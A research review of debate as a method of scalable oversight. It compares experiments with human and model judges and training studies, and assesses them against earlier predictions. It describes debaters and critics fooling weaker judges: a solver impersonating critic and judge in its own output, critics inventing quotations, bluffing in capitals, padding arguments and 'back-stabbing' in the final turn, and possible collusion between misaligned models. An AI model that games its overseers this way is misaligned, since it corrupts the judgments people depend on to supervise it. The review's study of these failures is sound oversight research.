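| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The other two judges, both small open models, also became less accurate. The larger models could already recall most of the facts, so they had little room to improve.

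To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in choosing the correct claim fell from 13% before debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The people in the study held their own beliefs, but the models were role-playing. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so a model that stuck to its error may just have been following the first instruction. Models without an assigned belief are a fairer test, and their results were mixed.

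*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a problem and defends its solution. A copy of that model, the critic, is free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids. A computer can check the solutions to both. In the consultancy condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it judged to be wrong.

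They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore can't score well, even when most solutions are correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems each can solve alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
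| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

(The first two pairs worked on the puzzles and the other three on programming. With simpler instructions for the judge, the third pair's gain fell to 7.3 points.)

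A wider gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a gain from debate, since the last pair had a wider gap than the third and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, which it was in the first three pairs but not in the last two. The judge also had to check the criticism. In the first three pairs, judges who reached the correct verdict after a debate had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time. gpt-oss-20B did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

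It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs that gained. This supports asking a second model for one independent criticism, which takes less compute than a debate, but gives little support to the 2018 idea that the criticism needs to be criticised too.

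In those three pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic's own score. Developers could therefore have used the critic's opinion directly and lost little. A judge is needed when the critic might lie, but these critics had no assigned answer to defend. The experiment shows that a weaker model can learn from a mostly sincere critic, which is easier than resisting a skilled liar.

### What the judge lacks and what the judge can follow

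Most of these results fit the rule that debate helps when the debaters have information or checking skill that the judge lacks, and the judge can follow the argument well enough to use it. Both conditions are easy to meet when only the debaters can read the story, because one quotation can settle the question and anyone can understand it. As a judge, Gemma 7B can't follow the argument well enough even when there is an article to learn from. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges copies of itself with nothing hidden, the debaters have no such advantage over the judge. The people in Carro and colleagues' study knew little about the technologies but could follow a plain explanation.

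The rule says more about whether advice helps than about why two advisers are better than one. A consultant has the same information as a debater, and human judges in the story experiment gained 18 points from consultancy alone. The further gain from debate depends on how often the single adviser is wrong and how easily the judge falls for it. The table keeps the comparisons apart, giving accuracy in the other condition first and accuracy after debate second:

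| Judges | No help, source hidden | One-sided adviser | Judge alone, same material as the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories | 60% → 88% | 78% → 88% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden stories | 48% → 76% | 54% → 76% | 92.5% → 76% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63% → 70% | 60% → 70% | – |
| People, little-known technologies | – | 49% → 58% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the same technologies | – | 77% → 79% | 85% → 79% |

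Some results do not fit the rule. Carro and colleagues suggested that Claude Sonnet 4 got worse because it was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it. But GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than Sonnet 4, so it should have had even less to learn, yet it improved. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates as an ordinary judge and 77% to 79% when told to imitate one of the human participants. These personas gave it an imaginary age, home town and set of opinions, which add neither information nor skill. The persona may have changed how carefully the model read the arguments, but the experiment does not test this.

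The rule's two conditions will also tend to conflict, because more capable debaters have more to teach a judge but may make arguments that are harder to follow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. They had many models judge debates between other models and compared each model's success with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The pattern was similar for stories and logic puzzles, but on questions about Wikipedia articles, general ability made little difference in either role.

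Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to these results and projected that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 rating points, even if developers could use a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so the projection gives debate almost no value at that distance. The projected success rates for the three other oversight games they studied were lower, at 9% to 14%, but they are not directly comparable because random play almost never wins those games. The debate figure is a simple extrapolation from models that nobody had trained to debate or to judge, so the true figure could be quite different. The finding that judges improve with general ability is more hopeful, but it is little help to human judges, who will not improve as fast as the debaters.

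## Training language models to debate

The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, so debates between models without that training cannot test it. A model may argue fairly before training but stop once training rewards it for fooling the judge. Training can also lead a model to tactics it would almost never have tried before.

The few teams that have trained debaters measured two different things. The earlier teams assigned each debater an answer and counted how often the judge then chose correctly. In 2026, two teams instead let models give their own answers and measured whether those answers became more accurate. The second approach comes closest to testing the original claim, because the model is free to tell the truth. Michael had said in 2024 that researchers had shown how to make the supervisor more accurate, but that they really wanted to make the trained model more accurate.

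### Early attempts with hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes what seems to be the first attempt to train language models to debate for oversight. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 2 each argued for an assigned answer to a QuALITY question, without seeing the other's argument. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read both arguments but not the story. Anthropic then trained the debater by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward was the margin by which the judge preferred the debater's answer. At the same time, Anthropic trained the judge on the correct answers.

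Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had not just become better at guessing. The debaters learned to win more often, but their training does not explain the improvement, since Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. The judge had learned to evaluate debates by training on correct answers, which supervisors of a stronger system would not have.

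A year later, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University found the missing relationship between training debaters to win and judge accuracy. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, first to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, and then to win. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The debate continued from each one to the end, and the judge stated its confidence in the debater's answer. Training made the debater more likely to give the speech that led to higher confidence. The debaters never saw the correct answers.

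The researchers trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge. Without this training, it agreed with a one-sided consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. When two copies of it debated each other, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than when two copies of the imitator did. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but the judge became no more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues added two new forms of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from:

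| Condition | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser, who defends the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One adviser for each answer, in separate sessions whose results the researchers average | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both advisers' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters' speeches, after each has read the other's opening | 77% |

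Double consultancy, in which the judge hears both sides but the advisers never see each other's arguments, accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. At most two points could come from refutation, and even those may arise because the advisers had trained as lone consultants. A second turn made the judge no more accurate, which is consistent with refutation adding little.

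The opponent seems to have mattered more during training. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Trained consultants quoted fewer, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters' skill also carried over to a judge they had never trained with. Their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had partly learned what worked on one judge. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score given by an imperfect judge without doing the task better.

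### Debate transcripts as teaching material

Debate can also help train a supervisor without training the debaters. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this in a setting where a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Researchers hope the strong model will outperform its teacher because it already contains much of the knowledge the labels are meant to convey. Two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters argued for and against each proposed answer. Four copies of a model half that size then learned to label answers using the debate transcripts, and the larger model trained on the average of their labels.

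On science questions, the larger model scored 92.6% when its teacher read debates, 91.5% when its teacher had none to read, and 93.4% when it learned from the correct answers. On the three other sets of questions, debate improved scores by 0.6 or 0.7 points. Lang and colleagues report that debate recovered between 57% and 77% of the gap between the weak teacher and the upper limit, but these shares look large mainly because the gaps are small. On one set, every model scored between 48.8% and 50.8%, about the same as guessing, so the 70% recovered there means little. Part of the gain also came from combining four teachers, which worked better than using one.

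The published example also does little to show the value of refutation. The dishonest debater says that electromagnets are too weak to lift scrap iron, and the honest debater essentially replies that they do lift it.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Google DeepMind published the most thorough study of trained debate in August 2026, two years after Kenton, Siegel and colleagues reported mixed results with untrained debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI model's verdicts supply the reward. They knew the answers, so they could tell when the model was fooling the judge, but they kept those answers out of the debate training.

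1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and argues against it, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

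One model played both the solver and the critic, under different instructions, and learned both roles at every training step. It was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could reason privately before each turn. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, much as a new model might surpass the older one that developers use to train it.

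| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, and using the correct answers raised it by 4.7. Kenton and colleagues therefore report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. This figure is imprecise, partly because only one run used the correct answers. If debate's true peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 73.7%, the share would be 23%. The researchers acknowledge that the interval is also overconfident, because its calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

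More importantly, training with a critic kept the solver's accuracy close to its peak through many further steps. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the solver's reward kept rising. The researchers could locate each peak only because they had the correct answers. Developers who rely on an AI judge because no answers exist would not know when to stop, and would probably train past the peak.

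Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none tested a lone solver on the slower schedule. But slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak or why the two kinds of solver ended up behaving so differently.

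Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the solver learned to fool the judge even faster. When they made the solver write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

To see whether training stabilized, they matched solvers and critics from stages 5% of the training run apart. Solvers kept improving for about the first 40% of training and critics for about the first 25%. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and lying returns. But with such a small gap between versions, they could have missed a slower cycle. The much smaller models that Guan and Hou trained on prover-estimator debate had fared worse.

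### Measuring a fooled judge

Because a judge who approves everything can still look accurate, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose a solver produces 70 correct solutions and 30 incorrect ones:

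| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Incorrect solutions approved | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 10 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 39% | 0.16 |

The second judge has almost stopped noticing mistakes, but its accuracy is still respectable. MCC falls whether the solver or the critic misleads the judge, which matters in debate because both have equal reason to do so. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the DeepMind runs without a critic but stayed stable for much longer in the debate runs.

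### What the lone solver learned

In one of the published transcripts, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumes that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and answers 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or letter 9 might arrive after some of the others are done, so the correct count is 704.

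The solver then wrote comments on its own work as if from the critic and the judge. In these comments, the critic found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge approved the answer.

This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of the lone solver's outputs when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them at 60%. During training, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers that faced a critic did not develop this impersonation, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

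Fooling the judge also seems to be easier to learn than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. Solvers that learned from correct answers then did much worse on new problems, whereas solvers that learned from the judge were only slightly worse at winning its approval. This is probably because a solver can reuse the same trick on the judge every time, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

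### How the critics won

In early runs without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer statements until they won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues concluded that with current models and rules, debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

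Limits of up to 150 words solved the immediate problem. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy did not drop. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who needs a long explanation.

Some of the short criticisms were good. One solver's answer to an algebra problem required an equation to have three positive solutions, and the critic pointed out that it had only one. At other times the critic quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether it specified real numbers.

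The critic's instructions had no lasting effect on how often it conceded. One version told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. With these instructions, the critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic may lie as long as its attacks make the solver's first answer more accurate, because users would only ever receive that answer. Aiming only for an accurate first answer is narrower than the 2018 hope that both debaters would be honest at equilibrium. The approach also requires both players to keep trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that were already misaligned could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

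The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly work out a problem itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the solver's work, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals.

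Letting the solver answer the critic helped considerably when the judge was weakened, but made no difference with the normal judge. With a rebuttal, the solver trained by the weakened judge came close to the accuracy it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. This is the best evidence from training for the 2018 idea that criticism needs to be criticised in turn, although the rebuttals also came to include text in capitals and accusations. The result doesn't fit easily with work on untrained models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found gains only for judges above a certain level of ability. The two kinds of weakness may differ, since DeepMind's weakened judge was a fairly capable model that wasn't given space to reason.

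Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could improve the critic. They froze the solver and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognise a mistake but had trouble getting the judge to recognise it, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. This counts against the second claim in debate's hard core, that a weak judge can settle a dispute between stronger systems by following one contested point.

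### Solvers instructed to be wrong

In another experiment, the solver had instructions to reach a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. It followed them at first, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Later in training it ignored the instructions and solved the problems, with about the same peak accuracy as a solver without them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it was easier to convince the judge by solving a problem correctly than by constructing a plausible error.

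The same thing happened without a critic, so it can't be attributed to debate. The critic made a difference later, when the solver without a critic had stopped following the instruction and started fooling the judge. In another version with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to mislead. The solver's accuracy rose even though the critic was still inventing arithmetic errors at the end of training.

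Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Training can teach a model to disregard an instruction, but a dishonest goal acquired through earlier training might be much harder to change, or the model might hide it while the judge was watching.

### Better solvers and worse judges

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained models in a similar game, with a less reassuring result. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, as both solver and critic. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model itself. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the longer version of the game, the solver could reply to the critic, and the critic then had the last word.

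With the smaller judge, solvers that trained with a critic became more accurate than a lone solver and less accurate than one that trained on correct answers. But in the longer game, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned what Wells and colleagues named the back-stab strategy, in which it first agreed that the solution looked correct, so the solver had nothing to rebut, and then called it wrong in the final turn.

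Solvers could learn from a judge who rejected most good work, as long as the judge was a little harsher on mistakes, because training compared eight attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still earn above-average rewards, and the solver learns to produce more like them.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to task difficulty. They argue that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, very roughly 500 words. On DeepMind's harder problems, both the solver and the critic still had mathematics to learn.

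This explanation fits the results well when Qwen was the judge. Qwen classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the different kinds of training then produced similar solvers. It fits the critic's tricks less well, which were worst with the smaller judge. DeepMind's own critics behaved similarly when the judge was weak, and they completely dominated the game when they had no word limit. A critic in the other study could write several times the 50 to 150 words DeepMind allowed. The judge's strength and the criticism's length therefore seem at least as likely to explain the difference, and rerunning the MATH experiment with a 100-word limit on the critic would be a simple way to test this.

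The studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, a critic made the solver more accurate when the judge was weaker than the solver. Wells and colleagues could not test whether debate prevents a collapse, because their lone solver was still improving when training ended. They also make only limited claims, since the published curves come from one random seed and the team had put more work into the instructions for debate than for the lone solver.

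Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, under which the critic gains only from a rejection, has no reason to be honest and speaks last. Possible fixes include penalising the critic heavily when the solver can show that an objection is baseless, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The researchers do not know whether such changes would make the game robust or just lead to a series of new tricks.

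### Does the critic need to train?

A cheaper experiment casts doubt on whether the critic needs any training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by picking the best of many samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, then 50 criticisms of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every criticism, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker model scored all the debates. Picking the best-scoring solution out of ten or twenty stands in for a solver trained to win, and picking the most damaging criticism stands in for a trained critic. This method lets researchers strengthen one player while leaving the other unchanged.

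Without a critic, picking the most convincing solutions to the programming problems lowered accuracy. Adding ordinary criticisms reversed this effect, but picking the most damaging criticisms instead made almost no difference. Rebuttals improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. A follow-up comment on the post traced most of the critic's benefit to averaging the judge's score over many ordinary criticisms, which makes the score less noisy and has little to do with the contest between the players.

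One example also shows that a winning criticism can itself be wrong. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. For a path of three points, starting in the middle, the program's formula gives six. A weak criticism gave the same answer and reported no error, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger criticism gave four as the answer and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. However, it takes one move to reach either end and an average of four more to reach the other, so the correct answer is five, and both the program and the stronger criticism are wrong.

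Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In preliminary runs, for which they give no figures, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic at all, so they consider joint training essential. Arcadia Alignment's method is limited here because picking from existing samples cannot teach a solver a trick that works on every problem. DeepMind's lone solver learned such a trick when it began to impersonate the judge, and over a long training run a solver might find another that gets past any fixed critic. If a fixed critic held up over such a run, developers would have good reason to prefer it, because it would never learn what fools the judge.

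## Which results were predicted and which were accommodated

The 2018 paper listed so many ways debate could succeed or fail that supporters of the method can match almost any result to a sentence in the earlier literature. Such a match is therefore weak evidence for debate. By the standards of Lakatos and Worrall, a result supports the programme only if someone stated the expectation, the result could have contradicted it, and nobody had already used the result to choose the debate rules.

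The table applies this to eight results. Its dates are publication dates, which cannot show what a team privately expected.

| Result | What earlier texts said | Did they risk being wrong? | What changed afterwards | New prediction and its test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments (December 2020) | 2018: could a debater slip in a hidden flaw? February 2020: liars will use flaws nobody can find to force a draw | 2018 no, it was a question; 2020 yes | New protocols in 2023, 2025 and 2026, the last two for stable arguments only | Stable arguments should resist the tactic; no good test yet | Problem foreseen, repair untested |
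| No gain for human judges (2022) | 2018: lying is harder than refuting a lie | Yes | Hidden stories, live exchanges, questions from the judge (2023) | Judges should now gain, and did; questions and extra rounds should matter, and in 2024 did not | Failed prediction, half explained |
| Gains with hidden texts (2023–2024) | 2018: hide a text to imitate superior ability, and honesty should win | Barely against an uninformed judge, more against consultancy | Nothing essential | Gains should recur with model debaters, and did | Predicted at modest risk |
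| Weak gains with nothing hidden (2024) | 2018: answers far beyond the judge's own ability | Yes | Conditions on what critic and judge can do (May 2026) | Gains only if the critic spots errors better than the judge; no test on fresh pairs | Not predicted, explained later |
| Stronger debaters help judges (February 2024) | November 2023: skill improves debate and worsens consultancy | Yes | A less gullible judge (September 2024) | The debate half held again, the consultancy half did not | Predicted |
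| Gains during training (August 2026) | 2018: self-play can approach an honest equilibrium | Yes | One solver and one critic instead of two equal debaters | A rebuttal should help a weaker judge more, and did | Partly predicted |
| Verbose critics and word limits (August 2026) | 2018: keep statements short to prevent manipulation | Not on this point | Limits of 50 to 150 words | Limits should stabilise other games; untested | Accommodated |
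| Fabricated critiques (August 2026) | 2018: both debaters tell the truth at equilibrium | Yes | Only the solver's first answer has to be accurate | A rebuttal should protect that answer, and did | Counterexample, met by narrowing the claim |

### Skill and accuracy

The prediction about stronger debaters is the best in the table. In November 2023, the NYU team concluded that debate becomes more accurate as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy becomes less accurate, but it had only people and GPT-4 to compare. Three months later, Akbir Khan's team reported both trends across 20 debaters. Flat or falling accuracy in debate would have counted against the claim. However, the two papers were not fully independent, since Samuel Bowman worked on both and Khan's team had probably started its experiments before the first paper came out. This overlap matters less under Worrall's version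 of the rule, because the NYU team did not need Khan's data to make its prediction.

Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk that the model judge in Khan's study accepted the lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts answers that often will become less accurate whenever consultants get better at defending wrong ones. After Michael's group trained a better judge, stronger debaters still made it more accurate, as predicted, but stronger consultants no longer made it less accurate.

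The half that survived also has a limit. Without a word limit, DeepMind's critics came to win almost every game by exploiting a bias in the judge, so their wins were not evidence that the judge was finding the truth. Khan's debaters had worked under software that exposed invented quotations. Irving and colleagues had stated a similar condition in 2018, writing that debate works only if the context that debaters reveal cannot be a lie.

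### Where the 2018 expectations met trouble

Because quotations were checked, it is unsurprising that judges who could not see a story learned something from debates about it. The prediction that debate would outperform consultancy was riskier, and debate led by about ten points with human judges in both 2023 and 2024.

The 2022 null results are failures, and the redesign that followed was legitimate because the new experiment could have failed too. Khan's team found that questions from the judge made no difference and that extra rounds didn't help, which counts against two explanations offered for the new experiment's success. The remaining explanation is that judges who cannot read the story have to rely on the debaters. If that is right, it is bad news for the case debate was meant for, in which the judge can see everything relevant but cannot evaluate it.

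DeepMind's 2024 study tested something close to that case and found little gain. The 2018 hypothesis concerned optimal play, and nobody had trained these models to debate, which could be a reason to discount the result as evidence against the programme. The same reason would also discount the gains found when the story was hidden from the judge as evidence for it, since those debates used untrained models too.

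Elasky and colleagues later proposed that debate helps when the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. They drew this condition from five pairs of models, so those pairs cannot also confirm it. The October 2026 study of little-known technologies is a weak test of the condition, because the larger models it used as judges already knew most of the facts.

That study did test one remedy from the 2018 list, pooling the verdicts of several judges. Pooling helped groups of human judges, for whom it was proposed, but Carro and colleagues found no pooling method that significantly helped groups of language models, however many judges they added. They see this difference as a reason to worry about training pipelines without people. Pooling removes errors that differ from judge to judge but does little about errors they all share.

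### Is stability a repair or a retreat?

Theorists responded to the problem of obfuscated arguments by restricting their newest guarantees to stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in their parts. In the terms of *Proofs and Refutations*, this could be either lemma incorporation or monster-barring, which merely excludes the awkward cases.

There is a good case for calling the stability requirement lemma incorporation, rather than a condition picked simply to suit the proof. An obfuscated argument works because one false claim among a thousand is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and stability rules that out. Barnes and Christiano came to the idea by studying this failure. They observed in 2020 that a judge can trust an argument that would need many flaws to fail, five years before anyone built a protocol on that idea. The lower bound that Li's team proved in 2026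 also supports this reading, because it shows that the difficulty with sensitive arguments is not limited to one protocol.

But a theorem with an extra condition applies only to cases that satisfy it. In 2025, UK AISI drew a diagram of the evidence a developer would need before relying on debate, and left the box for stability blank because it did not yet know how to support that claim. AISI argues that instability makes the method less useful but not unsafe, since prover-estimator debate returns no answer to an unstable question. Irving and colleagues similarly held that honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous. They also wrote that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to plead ignorance.

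In the physics debates of 2019, cross-examination stopped a debater from using "the iceberg" in two senses. The repair, prover-estimator debate, has no such protection. UK AISI accepts that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, and that people who judge only the lowest-level claims might never notice. It hopes that a later protocol will combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

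Adding the stability condition is lemma incorporation, which means making an assumption the proof needs an explicit condition of the theorem. This weakens the theorem as a claim about supervising AI systems on hard questions, because it now covers only stable arguments. Nobody has measured how many useful arguments are stable, so we don't know how much weaker the claim is. The condition does suggest an experiment that debate could fail. Researchers would measure the sensitivity of some real arguments, train debaters to obfuscate, and see whether honest debaters win on the insensitive ones.

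### Training and the promises of 2018

In response to the worry that debate would train AI systems to deceive, Irving and colleagues pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning already teaches agents to fool their reward functions. They did not predict that a critic would prevent this, but their hopes for self-play implied that it should help. DeepMind's solver learned to fool its judge when trained alone, but kept its accuracy when trained with a critic. The claim could have failed this test, so the result is a success, but only a partial one, because accuracy levelled off below what training on correct answers achieved. Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, and Kenton and colleagues cannot explain the shortfall.

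The word limits are harder to classify, but calling them a prediction would be generous. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, the agents take turns making short statements, so DeepMind's first runs, which set no limit on the critic, arguably broke the original rules, and adding limits only restored them. However, the 2018 paper gave a different reason for keeping statements short.

Short statements were meant to give the opponent time to expose attempted manipulation, but in DeepMind's main game the critic spoke last. The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long answers, which Khan's team had already found in model judges in 2024.

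Kenton and colleagues introduced the word limits after watching critics win almost every game, so the restored balance cannot count as evidence for the theory. It is somewhat more impressive that the limits worked at lengths up to 150 words, because a fix that depended on careful tuning would probably have worked at only one length. "AI safety via debate" (2018) did roughly predict the lopsided wins. It suggested that an agent learning to manipulate the judge might suddenly start winning all the time, which developers can watch for without knowing any correct answers.

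If those training runs came anywhere near an equilibrium, the fabricated critiques contradict the hope that both debaters would tell the truth there. With the weakened judge, DeepMind's critic invented quotations from a solution that the judge had in front of it. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a losing player gains by gambling, and suggested letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, so that a reckless move would lower the player's average score. DeepMind's reward could also take intermediate values, because it was the share of eight verdicts, but averaging verdicts does not reduce the incentive to gamble. A bluff that wins three verdicts in ten gets an average reward of 0.3 whether the judge gives one verdict or eight. The 2018 proposal needs a judge who scores how good the case is, which this experiment did not try.

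The one new prediction in this group concerned rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues hypothesised that a judge who cannot solve the problems alone would rely more on the debate and so gain more from an extra turn, and their results supported this. They published the hypothesis and the result together, which makes the prediction less impressive than one published in advance. The critic kept bluffing even when the solver could reply. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton then argued that the critic's lies are tolerable if the solver's first answer improves. That may well be a sensible goal for training, but it gives up one of the four promises made in 2018.

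### Did the comparisons get easier?

A sceptic could say that debate researchers moved the goalposts by changing their baselines. In 2022, debate failed to help judges who had the story and the best quotations. In 2023, the same group compared debate with consultancy instead, and debate did better. By 2026, debate was being compared with another training method, and one of the main measures was a correlation coefficient.

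In 2019, the OpenAI team had already planned a comparison very similar to consultancy, with a single explanation of a right or wrong answer, so the dates do not support the suspicion that researchers invented consultancy to rescue debate. The 2022 baseline was also less neutral than it looks, because the quotations that judges read in the control condition came from writers arguing for opposite answers. Those studies show that adding arguments to quotations chosen by opposing writers did not help judges, but they do not show that opposition is useless.

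Consultancy is also a more suitable rival to compare with debate. Lakatos wanted research programmes judged against their rivals, and without debate, developers would use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF.

Still, the switch made the test easier in one respect, because a ten-point lead over consultancy doesn't show that the arguments added anything beyond the quotations from both sides.

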